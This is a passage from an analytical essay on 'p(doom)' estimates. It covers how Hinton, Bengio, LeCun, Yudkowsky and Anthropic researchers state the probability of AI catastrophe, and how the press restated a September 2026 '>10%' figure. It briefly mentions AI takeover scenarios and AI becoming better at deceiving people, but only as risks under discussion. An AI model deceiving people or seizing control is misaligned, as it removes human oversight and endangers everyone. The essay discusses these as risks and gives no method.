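Ahmed is also a critic of the people she studied. She told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that policymakers who give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety lose time they could spend on problems with testable solutions. Her paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose authors reviewed one another's work. One of the editors said earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalize about people. He attributed these objections to pressure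 not to criticize, but they could also have been ordinary criticism.

Some of what Ahmed told Hendrix makes the camps harder to separate. She had met people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. Some computer science professors had taken grants from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried to free themselves from teaching, without looking into the beliefs behind the money. Hendrix added that Senator Chuck Schumer had tried to get everyone's p(doom) at one of his AI forums, though a number an academic gives a senator in that setting reveals little about academic norms.

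Safety researchers make some of the same criticisms. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some called their field insular and too fond of theoretical argument. The interviewer warned that his sample wasn't representative and that everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

### Asking machine learning researchers

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and added five on recommendation, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. The first 11 transcripts, released with *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, came from paid Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people Gates had cold-emailed.

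Field later used a language model to pull the main objections out of 42 of these interviews, and turned the top nine into statements for his survey. They include "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and the claim that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. None of the nine is an objection to probabilities. When these researchers resisted the case for AI risk, they seem to have argued mostly about machines and timing, as anyone with a low p(doom) might. But Gates was asking about arguments, so a researcher who distrusts percentages had little reason to say so.

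Many of the researchers interviewed may not have had a settled view to hedge about. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer, but being undecided is a simpler reason for not giving a number than any theory of probability.

Field finds two camps among his 111 respondents, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The division is weaker than these labels suggest. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was above 0.25, a threshold barely higher than the weak correlation he found between unfamiliarity and skepticism. On average, respondents from industry leaned towards agreeing both that future AIs will have no drives of their own and that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. Safety researchers stood out more clearly,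 but all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Whether researchers give numbers also depends on who asks them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team valued the answers as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. AI Impacts asked similar researchers for percentages, and nearly all who reached those questions gave a figure. The academic norm may therefore lie partly in the questions academics choose to ask, since AI researchers will answer in words or in percentages.

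### Three refusals from inside

Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known pessimist about AI, and public lists put his p(doom) above 95%, but he wants people to stop using the term. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He says he spent two decades telling people not to trade "AI timelines" (guesses at when powerful AI will arrive) at parties, and they then took up p(doom) instead.

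He objects that the figure ignores what people do about the risk. Christiano's estimate of the probability of takeover supports this objection, since it more than tripled when Christiano assumed that nobody tried to prevent a takeover.

He also points out that people who give the same probability may have very different models of what will happen. One person at 50% may expect companies to lose control of their AI systems, while another expects a war fought with AI weapons. They would want different laws, which their shared estimate wouldn't show.

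His third objection is that the intuitions are "pretty rough log-odds", and that forcing them into numbers may distort a person's own thinking. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors. Suppose an intuition is accurate only to within a factor of three in the odds. Someone who says 50% could then mean anything from 25% to 75%, and someone who says 95% could mean anything from 86% to 98%. The second person sounds much surer, even though both intuitions are equally imprecise in log-odds.

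Fourth, most people lack the calibration training they would need to give a meaningful number. This is a good reason not to ask a room of senators and guests for one, but it doesn't explain why practiced forecasters disagreed so widely in the 2022 tournament.

Finally, he thinks p(doom) works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder for people to think about the underlying questions without social pressure. A commenter on the post had seen people declare that anyone whose p(doom) is too high, or too low, should be ignored.

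Yudkowsky is confident about the danger but thinks a percentage is a bad way to convey why, so he is not an academic hedger. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, distrust the numbers because they think nobody has good grounds for them.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, sounds much more like an academic. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined, saying that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that asking for "off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do". His wording suggests that he had a figure in mind but thought sharing it would mislead people.

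In January 2024, Isaac King argued against using p(doom) with general audiences, mainly on grounds of persuasion. He thinks the term is ambiguous, puts off people who aren't used to probabilities, and has come to mark worried people as a group that is easy to dismiss. Campaigners against climate change and nuclear war, he argues, convinced the public without insisting on explicit probabilities for single events, and kept their numerical estimates mostly to academic settings. He would tell a general audience "It's risky" and give numbers only to listeners who understand probability, specifying the event each number refers to. King calls his argument "complete speculation". "It's risky" may put off fewer people than "40%", but the experiments on wording give reason to doubt his advice, because a listener could take the phrase to mean 2%.

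### Replies to the refusals

The LessWrong writer agrees that people fixate on p(doom), but still prefers "somewhere between X and Y" to phrases such as "very unlikely", because people mean different things by the phrases. Kent's colleagues and Budescu's participants did understand such phrases differently. However, in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the width of a range made no clear difference to readers.

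A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* who works on preventing AI takeover goes further, and thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. People in that line of work have to choose which situations to prepare for. Here is an invented example:

| | Careful AI company in the lead | Careless AI company in the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
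| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of takeover in it | 10% | 50% |
| What a project could achieve | Cut the risk by half, to 5% | Cut the risk by a tenth, to 45% |
| Reduction in the overall risk | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |

The project for the careless company is four times as valuable, although it removes a smaller share of the risk. Nobody could work that out from words like "likely" and "somewhat lower", or from the overall risk of 42%. The commenter accepts this, and says the most useful numbers are those that assume particular facts and precautions. The commenter concedes most of Yudkowsky's first objection but rejects his conclusion.

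Another commenter values numbers because people can check them against one another, as with Hickman's imaginary skeptic, whose figures were inconsistent. Someone else replies that a p(doom) is a summary of a person's thoughts, and that calculating with it makes as little sense as analyzing the grammar of an essay's last sentence to learn what the essay argued. This reply goes too far, because an inconsistency between two summaries is a sign that something is wrong in the thinking behind them, even if it doesn't reveal what.

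### A policy in place of a probability

Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One commenter answered that if AGI needs far more computing power than today's largest models, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build AGI for less than $50 million using a few published ideas, the commenter wrote, perhaps no policy would be enough. A reader learns from this answer what the commenter fears and which fact would change the plan, and would learn neither from "My p(doom) is 70%."

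The question also leaves unclear whose policy it means, and a regulator in Washington can do less than the signatories of a treaty. It is harder to answer than a question about p(doom), and it pushes people towards dramatic measures when several modest ones might do more good. One commenter compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

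The most serious gap in the substitute question is that it doesn't define "prevent". One commenter asked whether the policy had to bring the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find the source. A third suggested that the risk should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 40% with no new policy and 5% with a treaty would answer that no policy is needed if the standard is 50%, and that even the treaty falls short if it is 1%. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, so the substitute question still depends on an unstated probability.

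Asking for the chance of catastrophe both with and without a named policy would avoid this. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, had already tried more detailed questions. In 2021 he sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and in 2023 he made a chart where people could mark their views on many separate points. The LessWrong author thought the chart was too complicated for regular use, which helps explain why people still ask a cruder question.

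### Professors with numbers, and very wide ranges

Some professors give very high values of p(doom). David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto gave 85% on Shapira's podcast in 2025, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal gave 75% on another. Duvenaud specializes in probabilistic machine learning, so his training gave him no reason to avoid stating probabilities. But he has also led a safety team at Anthropic, and Krueger campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. Both belong to the AI safety community as well as academia, so they are poor evidence about professors in general. Lists of p(doom) values are no better, because they omit professors who decline to give a number.

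Other entries on these lists are so wide that they look like hedges. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, is listed at 10–90%. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is listed at the same range, but in August 2022 he wrote only that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover, if transformative AI arrived very soon, under 10% or over 90%. He was criticizing other people's confidence, and his own credence could have been 15% or 85%. The list also omits the condition about early arrival. The 5–50% listed for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is dated May 2025 but comes from an interview published in 2011.

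A range that looks wide in percentage points may be fairly narrow in odds.

| Range | Width in percentage points | Highest odds divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–90% | 80 | 81 |
| 5–50% | 45 | 19 |
| 1–10% | 9 | 11 |
| 0.001–1% | About 1 | About 1,000 |

By the last measure, someone who says "between 0.001% and 1%" is hedging more than Leike, though most listeners would probably think the opposite.

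Whether Leike's 10–90% counts as an estimate depends on what the listener needs to decide. The range conflicts with the estimates of most superforecasters, about half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and Yudkowsky. Shapira, who regularly asks guests "What's your p(doom)?" on his show, says that more than a third of them reject that range or get stuck on what the question means. He thinks the answer may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, but considers it the right place to start. The range is enough to justify a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, but not to decide on a drastic measure that makes sense only above 50%. A listener who takes the midpoint and reports Leike's p(doom) as 50% attributes to him a figure he didn't give.

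## Public statements: the Turing Award winners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. All three know the technology well and come from the same branch of research, so differences in expertise or training don't easily explain why they talk about catastrophe so differently.

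### Hinton's two figures

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed, said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable".

In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said his own estimate of the risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he considered 10–20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

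The higher figure is an independent impression, which a person forms from their own reading of the arguments. The lower one is closer to an all-things-considered view, which also treats other informed people's opinions as evidence. Suppose one researcher's impression is 50%, and four equally informed colleagues each have an impression of 5%. If she has no reason to think she is a better judge than they are, she might adopt the average, 14%. Her estimate would fall because four competent people considered the same arguments and were less worried, not because she had learned anything new about AI.

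Someone who can consult only this researcher should probably want her adjusted figure of 14%. But if all five experts adjust their figures and report 14%, a journalist who interviews them will find that they all agree and won't learn that one of them started at 50%. Averaging many guesses works best when people make them separately, so anyone collecting opinions should ask for unadjusted impressions, or at least ask whether each figure has been adjusted.

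Hinton's adjustment was large. Even if everyone he knows put the risk at zero, he would have to give his own impression a weight below 40% for an ordinary average to come out at 20% or less. (Averaging log-odds requires less deference, since an equally weighted average of 50% and 5% is about 19%.) Whether he should defer this much depends on how carefully the others have thought about the risk. Most respondents in Field's survey weren't very familiar with one of the debate's central ideas, and doubts from people who haven't studied the arguments deserve less weight.

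It isn't clear whether Hinton changed his own estimate or only the figure he gave in public. His phrase "I actually think" suggests that his credence was still above 50% and that 10–20% was the figure he was willing to defend in public. In June 2025 the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him to bet on either LeCun, who expects people to stay in control, or Yudkowsky, who expects extinction. Hinton said he would bet on a probability between theirs but didn't know where (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). A bet should reflect everything a person knows, so this answer is better evidence that his own estimate had changed.

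The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only Hinton's "more than 50 percent", which it describes as a personal estimate, while news reports usually give only his 10–20%. Both figures are accurate, but the first is at least two and a half times as high, so readers who see only one will get different impressions of how worried he is.

### One range for several events

Hinton has used 10–20%, or a figure within that range, for several different outcomes. The table draws on Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024), Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026* and NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

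| Interview | Event | Period | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | Human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| CBS, 2025 | AI takes control from people | None given | 10–20% |
| With the journalist Nicholas Thompson, undated | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| CNN, December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None given | 10–20% |
| BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

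Hinton uses one range for both AI takeover and extinction by an AI that has taken over, while Christiano gave the two outcomes quite different figures. Takeover should be at least as likely as extinction that follows from it, since people might survive under the AI's control.

The estimates also cover different periods. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10–20% chance over three decades would mean about 3–7% over the first. A 10% chance within ten years would then be an increase since 2024, unless he thinks nearly all the danger falls in the next decade. But on *Newsnight* he was calling someone else's prediction reasonable, which is a weaker claim than giving the figure as his own.

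His descriptions of his worry have also changed more than the range, so someone who followed only the percentage would have missed these changes. In December 2025, Mint reported, he was "probably more worried" than before because AI had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. In August 2026 he told CNN that he had become "a little less scared in the last year or so" because of the idea that people might build AI systems that care more about humans than about themselves. The two remarks can both be true, since the first is about how capable AI has become and the second is about a possible remedy.

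### A wild guess with a purpose

Hinton made his bluntest comment on the numbers in the CNN interview. The presenter, Phil Mattingly, quoted the 10–20% back to him and asked whether anything had made him more or less pessimistic. Hinton first replied that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", because the situation is too new for there to be good evidence (transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper*, 2026). He neither repeated the range nor withdrew it. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios article (Scribner, 2026), still attributed the 10–20% to Hinton based on that interview, then quoted his disclaimer.

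He had called the range a "wild guess" on CBS the year before, and "just gut" in the podcast with Bartlett. In the same CBS interview he said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on this. Experts do not agree that widely, and in the podcast he himself mentioned people who put the risk below 1% and described Yudkowsky as sure of extinction.

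Still, the wider range seems closer to what Hinton claims to know. From 1% to 99%, the highest odds are 9,801 times the lowest, while from 10% to 20% they are only 2.25 times as high. A listener who takes the narrower range literally will credit him with far more knowledge than he claims. But he does rule out some answers. On *Newsnight* he said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

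In Vienna in October 2026, Hinton placed himself between deniers, who say zero, and prophets of doom, who say 99%, according to news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. He explained that his figure is meant to show that extinction is a serious possibility, but also that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. A range of 5–30% would have conveyed both points. The phrase "a serious possibility" wouldn't have told listeners that Hinton expects humanity to survive, because, as Kent discovered, people use it for odds both above and below 50%.

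"If we do the right thing" is also a condition. Hinton told Bartlett that his gut figure rests partly on the hope that enough capable people, with enough resources, will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm anyone. His estimate, like Christiano's, seems to assume a serious effort at prevention, and he might well give a higher one if there were no such effort.

The same estimate can sound much more hopeful. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*, citing an interview in the Austrian newspaper Die Presse, reports that he puts humanity's chance of survival at 80–90%, which is the 10–20% figure restated as the chance of the opposite outcome.

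### How Bengio reached 20%

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian radio program *Background Briefing* that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for a catastrophic outcome. Unusually, he also said where his number came from, mentioning three inputs.

| Input | Bengio's figure |
| --- | --- |
| AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade | 50% |
| AI systems, or people using them, then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale | More than 50% |
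| People fail to hold off the attack | About 50% |

If the second input were exactly 50%, the product would be 12.5%. If it were 100%, the product would be 25%. To get 20% from these three numbers alone, it has to be 80%:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

Bengio didn't give the 80%, and he may have used other inputs too. For example, his total may include the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that arrives after 2033, which this calculation leaves out.

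The result is sensitive to small changes in the three reconstructed inputs. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives about 11%, and raising each by ten gives about 32%. A reporter could also quote 40%, which is the chance of catastrophe these inputs give if human-level AI arrives within the decade. His estimate covers a different event from Hinton's, because it includes attacks by people using AI and he didn't say that everyone would die.

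But Bengio's number is more useful to a critic than Hinton's. Someone who thinks human-level AI has only a 25% chance of arriving by 2033 can keep Bengio's other inputs and get 10%, and the two will know exactly what they disagree about. Bengio seems to want this kind of argument. Three weeks before the interview appeared, he posted the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, where he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

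Bengio (2023) also argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm could be so large. This argument would still hold if his 20% estimate were ten times too high. However, it still needs some lower limit on the risk, because it doesn't settle how small a probability one could safely ignore.

Bengio therefore used both arguments in the summer of 2023. He may since have come to rely more on the stakes, but there is little evidence of this. Public lists still give the 2023 figure, and *P(Doom)*, a prediction market on the next value he would state, still had none from him in September 2025. TNW's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* describes his more recent contribution as asking whether the systems now being built will develop their own goals and whether people will be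 able to detect and correct that in time. These two questions correspond roughly to the second and third inputs of 2023.

### LeCun's comparisons

Public lists of p(doom) values give LeCun's as below 0.01%, dated April 2024, with his explanation that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The comparison implies a much lower maximum than the percentage does. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for large asteroid impacts, or one in ten million over a century, which is a thousandth of 0.01%.

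In 2026, Scribner reports, LeCun used nuclear war as the comparison instead, saying that any guess is a wild one but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a weaker claim, because nuclear war is much more likely than a giant asteroid impact. Hellman's estimate for the use of nuclear weapons, 0.2–1% a year, comes to roughly 18–63% over a century. If one such use in 100 led to a nuclear holocaust (an invented proportion), the ceiling on the probability of AI doom would be between 0.2% and 0.6%, more than 10,000 times the ceiling implied by the asteroid comparison.

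LeCun may not have changed his mind, since anything less likely than an asteroid strike is also less likely than nuclear war. But someone compiling estimates who turned each remark into a percentage could report a huge rise in his p(doom).

LeCun can call every guess wild and still rank the risks confidently without contradicting himself, if he means that he can't say how small one chance is, only that it is well below another. The ranking is also useful, since a government that trusted him would deal with nuclear weapons first without needing a percentage. But "a lot less likely" gives listeners little idea of how large the risk is. Someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 30% this century could agree with LeCun and still have a p(doom) of 3%.

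### Two separate disagreements

How worried Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are about AI is a poor guide to how they think people should express that worry. Hinton and LeCun describe probabilities of AI catastrophe in almost the same words, though the lower end of Hinton's range is at least 1,000 times the figure that lists attribute to LeCun. Hinton and Bengio have given similar figures, but Hinton calls his a gut feeling, while Bengio calculated his from component estimates.

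Hinton and LeCun disagree about risk mainly because they disagree about whether people can control AI. According to Hinton, LeCun believes that because people build these systems, they will make them obedient and stay in charge. Hinton told CNN that it will be very difficult for people to keep power over AI much smarter than they are. Even if both men stopped using percentages, Hinton would presumably still want governments to regulate AI as strictly as medicines, and LeCun would still see less need for it.

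Bengio has asked how researchers who are generally rational and share humanist values can disagree so strongly. His answer, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, includes a call for more humility. Hinton's 10–20% is an example of such humility, but the same habit would change a skeptic's figure by a much larger factor. Suppose LeCun's own impression is 0.01% and he gives a one-tenth weight to Hinton's 50%. The average is about 5%, or 500 times his starting figure. Averaging log-odds would give only about 0.025%, so the method of averaging matters as much as the humility. LeCun could answer that an argument he considers wrong deserves no weight, whoever makes it, and nobody can resolve that without examining the argument itself.

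### What an interview can establish

In interviews on CBS and CNN, on Bartlett's podcast, and in the session that Digital Watch summarized, Hinton has said that his figures are not precise. This repetition is better evidence than a single interview, and it makes clear that he means the disclaimer, even though reporters often leave it out.

Interviews are much poorer evidence of a person's exact credence. The interviewer often supplies the number, as Mattingly did. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on *Newsnight* whether he put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. He might also have found 5% or 20% reasonable if she had asked about those figures. These men also lose nothing if a figure they give on air is wrong.

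Reporters can also describe an estimate as having changed when the speaker says it hasn't. When asked on Radio 4 in December 2024 whether his estimate had changed, Hinton said that it hadn't really, and was 10–20%. Okezone reported this as an increase of ten percentage points on the year before, and another guest on the program told him that his figure had gone up. He had given METR the same range six months earlier.

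Statements without numbers can be misreported too. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. Dozens of other people have won the Turing Award, so the views of three often-interviewed winners can't show what the rest think about the risk, or whether they would put a number on it.

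## A case in the press: "more than 10%" in September 2026

Hinton usually gave his figures in interviews, but Evan Hubinger put his in a public post, so anyone can compare his exact words with later reports of them. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

### Two posts, 83 minutes apart

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his thread at length. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability.

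Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

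X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. According to the IDs in the links in Gold (2026), *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Coxon posted at about 5:04 pm San Francisco time and Hubinger at about 6:27 pm. It was already Wednesday in London, which probably explains why CBS News's London report, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, dates Hubinger's post to Wednesday.

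A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that night that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that senior employees were generally the most concerned, but he didn't give a number either.

Hubinger's sentence is clearer than most statements of p(doom) because he names an event and a period and makes clear that the opinion is his own. But ">10%" has no upper limit, so it fits a credence of 11% or 90%. He also didn't say what he was assuming about efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

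### What the reports changed

Many outlets restated the figure within days. Maxwell (2026) covered it for the San Francisco site SFist in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and the Los Angeles Times explained the debate in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Shendruk (2026) criticized the number in her newsletter post *Stop trusting the extinction math*. The figure also appeared in *Shut It Down* (2026), on the South African site Briefly; in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), on a little-known AI news site; and in the French-language Canadian outlet L'Express. The table shows how these and other sources worded it.

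| Where | Chance | Period | Speaker | In place of "I personally think" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger's post | >10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger | (original) |
| CBS News, opening | More than 10% | Within the next decade | An Anthropic researcher | "he believes" |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Within 10 years | An Anthropic researcher | "says" |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | More than 10% | This decade | Anthropic safety researchers | "estimating" |
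| Shendruk, after quoting the post | More than 10% | By 2030 | Hubinger | Nothing |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon | "warns" |
| Briefly, headline | More than 10% | None | A former Anthropic employee | "warns" |
| Scribner, opening | "Non-zero" | The next decade | AI researchers | "acknowledged" |
| L'Express | 10% | Within 10 years | Coxon | "convinced" (in French) |

Writers reported the event almost unchanged, probably because "kill all humans" is hard to misread, but they were less accurate about the period. Those who put "this decade" or "by 2030" had probably confused Hubinger's "next decade", which runs to September 2036, with Coxon's "end of the decade". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 3.4% before 2030, while a 10% chance before 2030 would mean about 27% over the ten years. Giving the same percentage for the shorter period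 therefore makes the warning roughly three times as severe.

TRT Haber's Turkish report *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla* made the opposite mistake. It changed Coxon's "by the end of the decade" to "by the end of 10 years", which is roughly Hubinger's period.

Dropping "more than" turned a minimum into an estimate. Maxwell's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger hadn't stated. A 10% chance without safeguards could mean a much lower chance overall, if companies are likely to adopt them. Scribner's "non-zero" weakened the claim most, since even one chance in a trillion is non-zero. But "acknowledged" made an opinion sound like an admitted fact.

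Most of these mistakes appeared alongside accurate information. The body of the Los Angeles Times article gives the right period and names Hubinger. Chen's summary credits Hubinger with the figure, and Briefly quotes his post, though it says he "worked at" Anthropic. Readers who read past the headline could usually have found the error. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, explains that the figure is Hubinger's personal view and not Anthropic's, although it also puts a paraphrase of him in quotation marks.

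These examples show that such errors happened, including in a major newspaper, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the errors were.

### Hunch, alarm or marketing?

Critics mostly objected that the number had no basis. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Shendruk, quoting Narayanan and Kapoor, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that the public was being asked to trust a speaker's reputation instead of a method. She is right that there is no method. She also claims that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, but on the 2022 tournament questions whose answers are now known, members of the public did far worse than the participants. It is unknown whether the participants are also better at forecasting extinction.

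Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* went further and said that the figure meant absolutely nothing, since 10% could just as well be 90% or 0%. That may be fair if the figure is read as an estimate of the risk, but it is still informative about Hubinger's opinion, because "more than 10%" rules out 0% and 5%.

According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains the alarm well, but it makes the number seem better supported than it is, since an aircraft engineer would have test data and flight records to support such an estimate.

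Others suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Coxon gave up his financial stake in the company, which makes this explanation less likely in his case, though Xataka pointed out that this shows only that he believes his warning, not that he is right. The same evidence doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked there.

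Other safety researchers defended giving a rough number. In an essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He said he wasn't claiming precision, and that people have to act before the basic disagreements about AI safety are settled (summarized in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity*, 2026). According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he had said "10–90%" for some years because he couldn't narrow it further, and then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

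It is admirably frank, but the earlier answer was more informative. Someone who hears "50%" can't tell that it stands for anything between 10% and 90%. Hubinger's ">10%" is also consistent with Irving's whole range, so a listener can't know whether the two men disagree.

Some forecasts do conflict with Hubinger's. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the death of everyone by 2036. Killing everyone would include killing a billion, so these estimates can't both be right. The AI forecasters have no record on catastrophes of this size either, so their lower figures don't settle which estimate is right.

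Academics in machine learning disagreed about the danger, but mostly described it in words rather than probabilities. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the strongest dismissal. "Zero concerns" describes how worried LeCun is and doesn't necessarily mean he puts the probability at exactly zero. David Krueger gave a p(doom) of 75% on a podcast but gave the Los Angeles Times no percentage, saying, "We need to stop AI now."

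In Channel NewsAsia's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor in Sydney ranked five ways AI might kill everyone by probability. He ranked an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories among the least probable, arguing that intelligence isn't the same as power and that people would block the construction in court. He considered an engineered virus more probable. Unlike Hubinger's post, the article gives readers reasons they can dispute, but they can't learn from a ranking whether the most probable scenario has a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

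### Would words have been enough?

Gold, a software engineer, thinks people at AI companies should warn the public without "made-up" probabilities. He says most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead will assume it is an expert estimate. The experiments on how people read numbers make this plausible, but none tested a statement like Hubinger's.

Coxon had already done what Gold recommends. Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views, and the BBC reported more than 10 million for Hubinger's. The counts may come from different times, and many people who saw Hubinger's reply would have seen Coxon's words with it. Still, Coxon's post shows that a warning can reach a vast audience without giving a number.

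The number's own effect is harder to judge. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. But he did so as a senior employee who hadn't resigned, and he also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Either could have caused an uproar without a percentage. An early report, Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, led with Coxon's words and the missing plan. More than a week later, the summary of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, still included no number.

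Like Hubinger, Marks led a team at Anthropic, supported Coxon the same night and warned of extinction, and his warning covered a shorter period. Yet the headlines at CBS News, SFist and Xataka featured Hubinger's percentage, and none mentioned Marks. This suggests that editors find a percentage easier to put in a headline than "could happen in the next few years". But Hubinger's post was also blunter and included the admission about the plan, so we can't attribute the headlines to the percentage alone.

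A number also changes what people can argue about. The Los Angeles Times could ask in a headline whether there was really a 10% chance, whereas Coxon's "could" gave no figure to question. The BBC's report, reprinted by GDN Online, described the debate as shifting from whether AI poses a risk to how big the risk is. It also noted that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone.

Harford wonders whether exchanging such figures starts the serious conversations or helps people avoid them. He describes planners at a mainframe company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want mainframes or laptops. They would have built the wrong machines even if their forecast had been perfect. An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a government that doesn't know which kind of catastrophe to prepare for.

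### Eight million expected lives

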